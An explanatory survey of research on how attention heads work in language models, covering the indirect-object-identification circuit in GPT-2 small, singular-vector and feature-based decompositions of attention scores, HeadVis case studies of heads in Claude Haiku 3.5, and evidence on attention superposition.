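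In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to identify every attention head that GPT-2 small uses for the task. (A different Wang and colleagues designed Linformer.) They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's pre-softmax score for the right name minus its score for the repeated name. It averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, possibly because it requires the right name to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

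A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 heads.

### Induction heads

Some of these heads are induction heads, a type that Elhage and colleagues had already described. An induction head raises the probability of token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. For example, if a text contains "fork blue seven" and later "blue" again, the head raises the probability that "seven" comes next.

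1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "seven" attends to "blue" and copies information about it into the residual vector at "seven".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "blue" has a query that matches keys containing the information "the token before this one was blue". It therefore attends to "seven".
3. The induction head copies "seven" to its output, which raises the probability that "seven" comes next.

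The induction head's attention map shows that the head attends heavily to "seven" but not why, because a different head supplied the information in the key.

Wang and colleagues looked for such heads by giving GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Grammar and meaning can't guide attention in such a text, so a head that attends from a repeated token to whatever followed its first occurrence must be matching the sequence. Two of the five heads that did this most were 5.5 and 6.9 (layer 5, head 5 and layer 6, head 9, counting from zero). Both were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token. This test finds heads that match identical tokens, but other heads match by sound or meaning.

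The same heads have a different role in the IOI task. At the second "John", they attend to "went", the word after the first "John", but the task doesn't require predicting "went" again. Later heads use this output to locate the first "John". So a label that was well tested on one kind of text may not describe what the head does on another.

### From attention maps to path patching

Wang and colleagues chose which heads to examine by intervention, and used attention maps to get ideas about what individual heads did. They worked backwards from the prediction with a method they call path patching, which measures how one part of the model directly affects another. To test how a head affects a later part of the model (the receiver), they did the following:

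1. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", and stored every head's output.
2. They ran the original prompt again with the chosen head's output from the copy, while holding all other heads at their original outputs. They stored the value that the receiver would have had.
3. They ran the original prompt once more with that value at the receiver, let everything after it respond, and measured the logit difference.

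Ordinary activation patching lets later heads respond to the changed head, so its result combines the direct effect with all the indirect ones.

Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, had the largest direct effect in favour of the right name. At the final word, "to", they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. Consistent with this, the more attention they gave a name, the more their output raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV matrix, as if the head had attended only to that name. Over 95% of the time, the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers.

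Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits. An attention map does not show how these negative name movers differ from ordinary ones, because the difference is in the OV weights. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

To find what directs the name movers to "Mary" rather than "John", Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries and identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they replaced the signals from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

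At "to", the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. This might suggest they pass on the name "John" so the name movers can avoid it. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names, the positions of "Mary" and the first "John" swapped, or both changes. The table shows the resulting logit difference.

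| | Original positions | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing the name weakened the preference for "Mary", but swapping the positions reversed it. The S-inhibition heads therefore mainly pass on the location of the first "John", although they do not directly attend to that token. Their attention maps show that they read from the second "John", but earlier heads had already written the location of the first into the vector there.

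The location comes from heads that attend from the second "John" to either the first "John" or the word after it. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from prompts with altered positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

| Type of head | Number | Where it attends | Proposed role |
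|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Records which word came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signals the repetition and its location |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Signals the repetition and its location |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From "to" to the second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | From "to" to "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
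| Negative name mover | 2 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Replaces missing name movers |

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model, but they count each head separately at every token position. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads. They also established some heads' roles less well than others. For instance, they did not examine the weights to check that the duplicate-token heads detect repeated tokens.

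### Backup heads and self-repair

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. They used mean ablation, taking the averages from prompts with three unrelated names. These averages preserved information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name was repeated. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had compensated for the loss, an effect known as self-repair. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name movers, whose direct effect became important only after the ablation. Four of them normally behave much like weak name movers, while the others attend to both names or mainly to "John". After the ablation, the negative heads lowered the correct name's logit less than before, and one began to raise it.

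Ablation can therefore make an important head look unimportant. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, a backup head adds 0.5 and a negative head subtracts 1, for a total of 2.5. After the name mover is removed, the backup head adds 2.6 and the negative head subtracts only 0.2, for a total of 2.4. The ablation lowers the total by only 0.1 because changes in the other two heads offset most of the loss of the name mover's direct contribution. Path patching would have measured the full contribution of 3 because it holds the other heads fixed.

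GPT-2 was not trained to withstand this particular ablation. Wang and colleagues guess that its robustness comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

### How complete is the circuit?

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance by this measure. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1. A test of faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the smaller circuit, even though it left out more of what the model can do.

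They therefore also removed the same heads from a circuit and from the full model and compared the results, which should stay similar if the circuit is complete. The 26-head circuit passed this test when they removed random sets of heads or whole types of head, whereas the 13-head circuit did not. But when they searched for the sets that made the results differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09 for the larger circuit. Those sets mixed several types of head, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

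The circuit also omits the feed-forward blocks, which the researchers left in place when they tested it. Removing a single block usually had little effect, but removing all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit describes how attention moves information between words, but not what the rest of the model does with it.

Even so, the circuit led to a successful prediction on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by picking the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the errors weren't caused simply by adding a sentence. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the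 circuit. On the new prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", behaviour that the circuit doesn't cover.

### Splitting an attention score into terms

Path patching identifies which heads affect which, but it treats each head's output as a whole vector. Of the 64 directions that a head in GPT-2 small can use to decide where to attend, it may need only a few for a given pair of tokens. SVD offers a way to find them. If we write the QK weights as W_QK = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ, the score between positions i and j becomes

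xᵢᵀW_QK xⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ·xᵢ)(vₖ·xⱼ)

where we ignore the division by √d. A term is large only if the attending token's vector has a component along uₖ and the other token's vector has one along vₖ. The largest singular value therefore need not produce the largest term.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, found that a few of these terms often carry the signals that heads in GPT-2 small use for the IOI task. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), they developed this into a method for tracing why a head attends to a token. They look for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that, without what those components wrote in those directions, the head would not have attended to the token.

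Softmax makes this difficult because a token's weight also depends on every other token's score. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, gives the substitute they used, which they call relative attention. It is the token's score minus the average score of the other visible tokens:

cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − average of sᵢₘ over all visible m other than j

If a token gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. Relative attention is linear, so it can be split into one term for each singular direction. Here is an invented example with three directions.

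| Direction | σ | Attending token's component | Other token's component, minus the average | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The total is 2.6. Franco and Crovella keep the fewest directions whose terms reach the total, which here is only direction 2. Keeping the direction with the largest singular value would have preserved almost none of this score.

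The method next finds which earlier components wrote the 1.5 in direction 2. The residual vector is the sum of those components' outputs, so its value along any direction is the sum of their values along that direction. Suppose head A wrote 1.3, head B wrote 0.4 and a feed-forward block wrote −0.2. Multiplying each by 2 and 1.0 gives contributions of 2.6, 0.8 and −0.4. Head A contributes most of the total of 3.0, so the method traces the attention to head A. It does the same for the token being attended to, then repeats the process for head A's own attention. This yields a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, without any patching.

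The trace so far is a calculation of where the head attends. Franco and Crovella also intervened on the signals in the model to test whether they affect its answers. The interventions changed the model's performance on the task, although the residual vectors stayed very similar to the originals, as measured by cosine similarity. A signal can therefore affect the answer even if it is a small part of the vector. Some of the traced signals directed heads towards attention sinks.

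### Different circuits for different prompts

A weakness of relative attention is that a signal can raise it without changing the attention weight much. For example, if three tokens have scores of 1, 5 and −10, the first token's relative attention is 1 − (−2.5), or 3.5. But softmax gives it only 1.8% of the attention, because the second token's score is much higher.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that this approximation had added spurious components to the earlier traces. Their method, ACC++, calculates the attention weight with the actual softmax. It also considers each pair of a component and a direction separately, whereas the earlier method chose components and directions independently. It ranks the pairs by estimated effect and removes them in order until the attention weight drops below a threshold.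 On the IOI task, the average number of connections in a circuit fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Most signals used only one singular direction.

They then compared the circuits for individual prompts. The right name, Mary, comes first in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and second in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small's circuits divided cleanly into two groups according to this order. The circuits in Pythia-160M, another small model, formed more groups, which followed the wording of the prompt instead.

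Many signals were the same in both of GPT-2's groups, but the signals that name mover 9.9 received differed greatly between them. When the right name came second, four heads marked it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote the same signal at "to", and head 9.9 attended to the name because the two signals matched. This cannot work when the right name comes first, and head 9.9 then relied on more general signals about sentence structure.

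The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping. A language model wrote the descriptions from examples of text, and a language model also judged whether they fitted. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted relevant examples significantly better than random ones, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive, not conclusive.

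Wang and colleagues averaged over both name orders, so their circuit could not show this difference, but their experiments provide causal evidence consistent with it. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John" turns one order into the other. When they patched in S-inhibition signals from prompts with the names swapped this way, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The two orders therefore evidently involve different signals, and the difference affects the answer.

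The same heads can also carry different signals in different languages, so the list of heads a model uses may stay the same even when the signals change. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language.

### When a singular vector matches a feature

These methods use singular vectors as candidates for features, the directions a model uses to represent particular properties of a token. SVD does not guarantee that the two match, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another and a model's features may not be.

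In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when this alignment occurs. They trained a toy model that has one attention head and represents 20 features in ten dimensions. The head had to attend from tokens containing one chosen feature to tokens containing another. After training, W_QK had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lined up with the two chosen features.

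They also prove a more general result. Let x₁ be the feature the head has to detect in the attending token, and let Σ = XXᵀ, where the columns of X are all the features that can appear there. After training, the singular vector u₁ points in the direction Σ⁻¹x₁. This is the same direction as x₁ if the features are spread evenly in all directions, but it can be quite different if they are not.

For example, suppose there are two features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.8, 0.6). The formula gives u₁ = (0.6, −0.8). This vector is perpendicular to x₂, so the head responds only to x₁. But u₁ is 53 degrees from x₁. The direction the head uses to detect a feature may therefore differ from the direction in which earlier layers write it.

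When a head responds to several pairs of features, the features can all match singular vectors only if they are nearly perpendicular. Training produced this arrangement in a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the head had to respond to 20 pairs. Each pair had a different strength. If two pairs had equal strength, they would have equal singular values, and SVD could return any rotation of the two directions.

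Nobody can observe the features in a real model directly to check for a match. But if there is a match, only a few singular directions should account for each attention score, so Franco and colleagues tested for that. They report evidence of it in GPT-2 and Pythia. This supports using singular vectors as candidates, but it does not show that any particular vector is a feature.

### Scaling and swapping singular directions

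Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, selected directions by their effect on the model's predictions. They applied SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head and to the matrices in the feed-forward blocks, then gave each singular direction a mask value m between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the mask values, using the loss

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ m

where p is the original model's prediction and p_m is the masked model's. The first term penalises changes to the prediction, and the second penalises the use of many directions.

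In the OV and feed-forward matrices, a low mask value keeps the direction but replaces most of its input with input from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. At m = 0.3, for example, 30% of the input comes from the original prompt and 70% from the altered one. In the QK matrices, a low value only weakens the direction, because Ahmad and colleagues wanted each head to keep a single measure of similarity.

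A small share of the directions was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour closely on the IOI task. Each name mover head had several important directions, so a single head may perform more than one function. Scaling individual directions also reliably changed the model's predictions on a task where it had to choose between "he" and "she".

Both experiments measure effects on the model's answer. Scaling a direction shows that it can influence the answer, but the model may not ordinarily vary that direction as much. The masks show that the selected directions suffice for the task, but training could select a sufficient set that leaves out other directions the model uses, just as the 13-head circuit left out heads the model uses. Swapping part of a vector can also activate a route that the model does not normally use, a problem known as the subspace patching illusion.

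### Contrastive covariance and random subspaces

If researchers already have a specific property in mind, they can look for the directions that represent it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this by comparing two sets of keys. The first set matches the query in the chosen property and the second does not, while everything else stays the same as far as possible. They then calculate

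ΔC = average of qk₊ᵀ − average of qk₋ᵀ

where q is a query, k₊ is a matching key and k₋ is one that doesn't match. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. The SVD of ΔC gives the directions that represent the property in the queries and in the keys, and its effective rank gives the number of dimensions involved. Lee and colleagues count the singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of squares.

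They first tested the method on small attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties, each with a number of dimensions they had set. The method recovered the correct numbers when the head had enough dimensions for both properties. When it had too few, the head compressed the properties into shared directions and the estimates were wrong.

To test the directions causally, they took the keys at two positions and swapped only the parts along those directions. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention from the original position to the other one. Swapping along the same number of random directions moved much less attention.

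This comparison with random directions is necessary because any swap makes the two keys more like each other's originals. But Lee and colleagues warn that random directions do better as their number approaches the dimension of the head, because the swap then exchanges almost the entire key. On average, swapping r random directions out of d transfers a share r/d of the difference between the two scores. Suppose only two positions are visible and the original score is higher by 4.

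| Random directions swapped | Average share transferred | Remaining difference in scores | Attention on original position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4 | 98% |
| 5 of 128 | 4% | 3.7 | 98% |
| 8 of 16 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 12 of 16 | 75% | −2 | 12% |

(The last column applies softmax to the average difference.) If a researcher's chosen directions move most of the attention, that is evidence that they are special when there are only five of them out of 128, but not when they span three quarters of a head's dimensions.

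Lee and colleagues then studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, which have much larger heads. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories had rank one, meaning a single direction. Swapping keys along these five directions moved attention from one category to another far more effectively than swapping along five random ones. The swap didn't move all the attention, so these heads must also use information that the method missed.

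Other heads find which box contains an object, given a list of nine objects and their boxes. The order of the objects usually took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object took up nine or ten. Swapping both sets of dimensions moved most of the attention to a different box, while random swaps had a negligible effect.

Lee and colleagues would have learned less from ordinary PCA alone. When they applied it directly to the keys and queries, the first few components clearly separated the objects by order. But they could not determine from the plot alone how many dimensions the order occupied, or find where the model represented the objects' identities without searching through combinations of components.

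The contrastive method is also limited because researchers must decide in advance what to look for. The toy heads sometimes split what the researchers had defined as a single property into several independent parts.

### Causing the attention map and causing the answer

An intervention can change where a head attends without changing the model's prediction, because the head's values may be close to zero, as at an attention sink, or because backup heads may compensate. An intervention that affects only the values can also change the prediction while every attention map stays the same. The experiments on singular directions and circuits therefore support different causal claims.

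| Experiment | Outcome measured | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a head's direct path to the output (Wang and colleagues) | Logit difference | The head's output affects the answer |
| Patching S-inhibition signals into name movers' queries (Wang and colleagues) | Attention and logit difference | The signals affect the map, and through it the answer |
| Tracing signals with ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | Calculated attention weight | The signals cause the map |
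| Removing traced signals from the model (Franco and colleagues) | Performance on the task | The signals affect the answer |
| Masking or scaling singular directions (Ahmad and colleagues) | Model's predictions | The directions affect the answer |
| Swapping parts of keys (Lee and colleagues) | Attention | The directions cause the map |

Patching the name movers' queries is especially informative because a head uses its query only to set its attention weights, so any effect on the answer must pass through the name movers' attention maps. The same is true of keys, so Lee and colleagues could also test the whole sequence with their swaps if they recorded which box the model named.

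## Heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 viewed across ordinary text

Wang and colleagues assigned roles to heads in GPT-2 small using 15 sentence templates, but the same induction heads behaved differently on repeated random text. To learn what a head does in general, researchers have to observe it on the full range of text the model reads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) does this for a few heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial language model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. It reports that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

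Their tool, also called HeadVis, shows the texts where each head's attention is strongest, the tokens the head most often attends from and to, and a PCA plot of its queries, keys and outputs. The released code, Anthropic's *headvis*, skips the first token when searching for strong attention, presumably because attention sinks would otherwise fill the list. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

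### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

HeadVis splits attention scores into features from a learned dictionary, whereas Franco and colleagues split them into singular directions. The dictionary is related to the sparse autoencoders that Lim and colleagues adapted to new inputs. For Haiku, it has ten million features, each labeled based on the texts where it is active.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the method. They write each residual vector as

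x = Σ a_f d_f + b + e

where d_f is the direction of feature f, a_f is its strength in that vector, b is a constant and e is whatever the dictionary misses. Substituting this into the score xᵢᵀW_QK xⱼ (again without the √d) gives one term for every pair of a feature f at the attending token and a feature g at the attended token:

a_f a_g (d_fᵀ W_QK d_g)

The score is exactly the sum of the terms for all the pairs and the terms that involve b and e. Here is an invented example for a head processing poetry.

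| Feature at the attending token | Feature at the attended token | Strengths | d_fᵀ W_QK d_g | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line ends in "ee" sound | Newline after "ee" sound | 2 × 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Line ends in "ee" sound | Newline | 2 × 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Poetry | Newline after "ee" sound | 1 × 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Poetry | Newline | 1 × 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the constant and the errors add 0.4, the score is 4.0, and the matching sounds account for three quarters of it. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores but not the competition between them in softmax. They can also calculate the terms for every other position, but must search by hand for the ones that matter.

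A similar calculation on the OV side links features at the attended token to the features that the head writes.

### Matching line endings by sound

Luger and colleagues searched for induction heads by measuring how much attention each head gives to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. In Haiku's early layers, such heads often copy literally, but in the middle layers they match more loosely. The measure misses these looser matches because it counts only identical tokens.

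In one poem, a middle-layer head attended from "gleam" to the newline after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The leading pair of features was an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a newline after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the head's OV side read a feature for "newline" and wrote one for predicting a newline, so only where the head attended was looser. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

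The attention map alone might have suggested a head that tracks line endings. The attribution is evidence that sound also matters to the head, but only if the features' labels are right. Replacing "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme would test directly whether it does.

### Three behaviours in one head

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Some early heads attend from each newline to the previous one, which lets the model estimate the line width. Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text and found two further behaviours.

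| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Newlines | A newline | An earlier newline |
| Years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Long words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The second and third behaviours involve numbers and words that Haiku receives as two or more tokens. To check whether the head itself processes the three cases differently, the researchers ran PCA on the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They coloured the points by behaviour, using rules that depended only on the tokens. In all three plots, the behaviours formed separate clusters within the first few components. The researchers are fairly confident that this head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated behaviours.

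Even so, they use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because directions with high variance may have no effect on the attention score, and behaviours can differ in directions that the plot leaves out. The choice of tokens is also a reason for caution, since "1", "interpret" and a newline are so different that random query and key weights might separate them too. Running PCA with random weights would show how much the head's own weights contribute.

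Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test, which is to find weights for three heads that each have one of the behaviours and together reproduce the original head's output. They have not yet done this.

In individual examples of the years behaviour, the attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the attributions had revealed this limit, and its cause is unknown. An attribution accounts for a score the model has already computed, so a correct account of "1776" does not predict what the head will do with "1990".

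### A head whose vectors form one cloud

Haiku answers "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Kamath and colleagues traced this to heads that attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

When Luger and colleagues examined one of these answer-selection heads on ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active when the model was labelling the sentiment of a text or following a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attended to and copied content with a feature marking it as relevant. PCA of its queries, keys and outputs produced one continuous cloud.

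A single cloud does not establish a single behaviour, and the features looked unrelated. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. Luger and colleagues therefore multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and searched for other features with similar keys. The closest were other markers of relevant content, although these features were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. Perpendicular vectors can produce the same key, as when key weights of (1, 1) map both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

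The same procedure gave a different result for the line-width head. The features closest to one of its year features were all about years.

Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head probably has one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to check against the rest, since "relevant content" could describe almost anything that a head copies.

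### Attending to what doesn't belong

Most of the fourth head's attention is between places, but some involves people and sports teams. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, although of the two, only Modrić had played for Real Madrid.

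A systematic test used 185 generated sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If attention didn't depend on which country each city was in, the expected figure would be about 20%.

The head's weights help explain this behaviour, which the researchers call same-set suppression. Using short separate prompts, they computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the averages. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17. The head therefore reverses the sign, and a standard similarity measure on the residual vectors would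 pair each country with the cities this head avoids.

These figures suggest that the head lowers the scores of a country's own cities more than it raises the scores of foreign ones. Softmax can turn this into heavy attention on the foreign city. If four cities have scores of −2 and the foreign one has a score of 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention among the five and each of the others gets 9%. The attention map then highlights the foreign city because the other four have negative scores.

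The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. Some examples did not involve places, and others had attention between places in the same region. In one example, 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") went to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The feature pair with the highest attribution was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".

The text was about a trip to Zambia, and the word "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation, appeared earlier in it. The researchers found an earlier head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features into the residual vector at "a". The later head's keys then read those features, as an induction head's keys read what a previous-token head has written. The later head's attention map shows only that it attended to "a".

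To test this explanation, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other place names.

| Place name | Attention on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries (median) | 0.27 |

Same-set suppression predicts the low figures for Zambia and Lusaka. But it leaves much of the original 0.87 unexplained, because attention to "a" was 0.27 or less for about half of the other countries. The experiment also changed only the attending token. Blocking the earlier head's output at "a" would test whether the Zambian features there cause the attention. Luger and colleagues say they have isolated only part of what this head does with places.

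### From attention to the model's answer

For these four heads, Luger and colleagues measured attention weights, scores and the vectors behind them, but they report no experiment in which they changed a head and recorded Haiku's prediction. The two earlier studies did run such experiments on related mechanisms.

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". Kamath and colleagues selected the heads most involved in linking the final "Aunt" to the earlier "Sally", roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and removed features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from those heads' keys at "Sally". Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Because the researchers changed only the keys, the change could affect the answer only through the attention maps. They suspect they needed so many heads because later heads compensate, as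 the backup name movers do in GPT-2. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

Kamath and colleagues also tested the multiple-choice mechanism. Weakening the "correct answer" features in the keys at option B, and adding them at another option, changed Haiku's answer. In another experiment, Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of certain heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". These are causal results about particular prompts, and the researchers do not expect a head to play only the role they describe.

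In their work on line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues followed PCA with causal tests. They averaged Haiku's residual vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variance between the averages. Removing the main components from an early layer increased the model's error mainly where the next token was a newline. Replacing the vector's values in the six dimensions with those for a different count changed where Haiku broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the directions PCA finds may also carry unrelated features, though they consider this less likely here because the character count is active on most tokens.

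Looking at ordinary text also helped the researchers predict an error. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@", which separates sections in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it and Haiku became much less likely to predict the newline, which it had given a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. They tried 180 two-character strings in all. Most had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols and delimiters. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to reduce the newline's probability more.

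### Features spread across several heads

The line-width head has several behaviours, but a single behaviour may also involve several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition when the heads share features in a way that can't be seen by examining any one head. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it in an 18-layer language model. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

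They trained a replacement for one attention layer, called a multitoken transcoder, with 100,000 features. Each feature works as follows.

1. It detects something in the residual vector at one position.
2. It moves this information to other positions using a weighted combination of the original heads' attention maps. The weights form the feature's head-loading vector.
3. It writes the result in a single direction at the new position.

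For example, suppose a feature has loadings of 0.7 on one head and 0.5 on another, and those heads attend to a token with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The feature's weight on that token is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.52.

For comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. But a replacement that can combine heads is more flexible, so we might expect it to fit better even if the original model did not organise its features across heads.

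A separate experiment used sparse autoencoders trained on the value vectors from two layers. To reach the same error, one autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones, which suggests that the layers share some features.

Their summary calls the evidence for attention superposition significant. Luger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the update, are more cautious. They still suspect that features are spread across heads, but write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

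Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, offer more direct evidence from a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into rank-one parts, trained so that those unnecessary for a given input could be removed with little harm. Most parts of the query and key matrices had weights in every head of the layer. Removing one part of the query matrix sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other part had no visible effect on this attention.

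This experiment shows that several heads share a mechanism for directing attention, but it did not measure the model's predictions. The removed part was also active on about 97% of tokens, so it may be closer to a general preference for recent text than to a specific feature. One of the heads can be recognised as a previous-token head from its average attention, whereas Luger and colleagues want an example that is hard to interpret from any single head.

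### How many dimensions does a behaviour need?

Jermyn and colleagues also used clustering to study how many directions an attention behaviour writes. Predicting "mind" after "keep … in" might need only one, while an induction head needs many because it can copy many tokens. Each transcoder feature writes one direction, so a behaviour that needs many should appear as many features with similar head-loading vectors. If behaviours fell into these two distinct types, k-means should find many small clusters and a few large ones.

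The cluster sizes formed a continuum that followed a smooth power law, and this held as the researchers varied k over a wide range. The autoencoder trained on two layers gave a similar distribution. This is evidence against two distinct types, but cluster size is an indirect measure of dimension. It also depends on how many features the dictionary has for each behaviour and on how k-means divides a continuous cloud.

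On the QK side, they tried to reproduce attention maps with features that each contribute a rank-one table of scores. They could not match the maps well while keeping the number of active features far below the head dimension. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding more features did not improve it. They suspected that rank-one pieces were inadequate, though their training method may also have contributed to the poor match.

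Luger and colleagues also doubt that sums of rank-one heads can approximate every real head. They think many attention features may have a rank of only two to six, but some, perhaps including the answer-selection head, may be "irreducibly high-rank". No small set of directions would describe what such a head does, even if it had only one behaviour.

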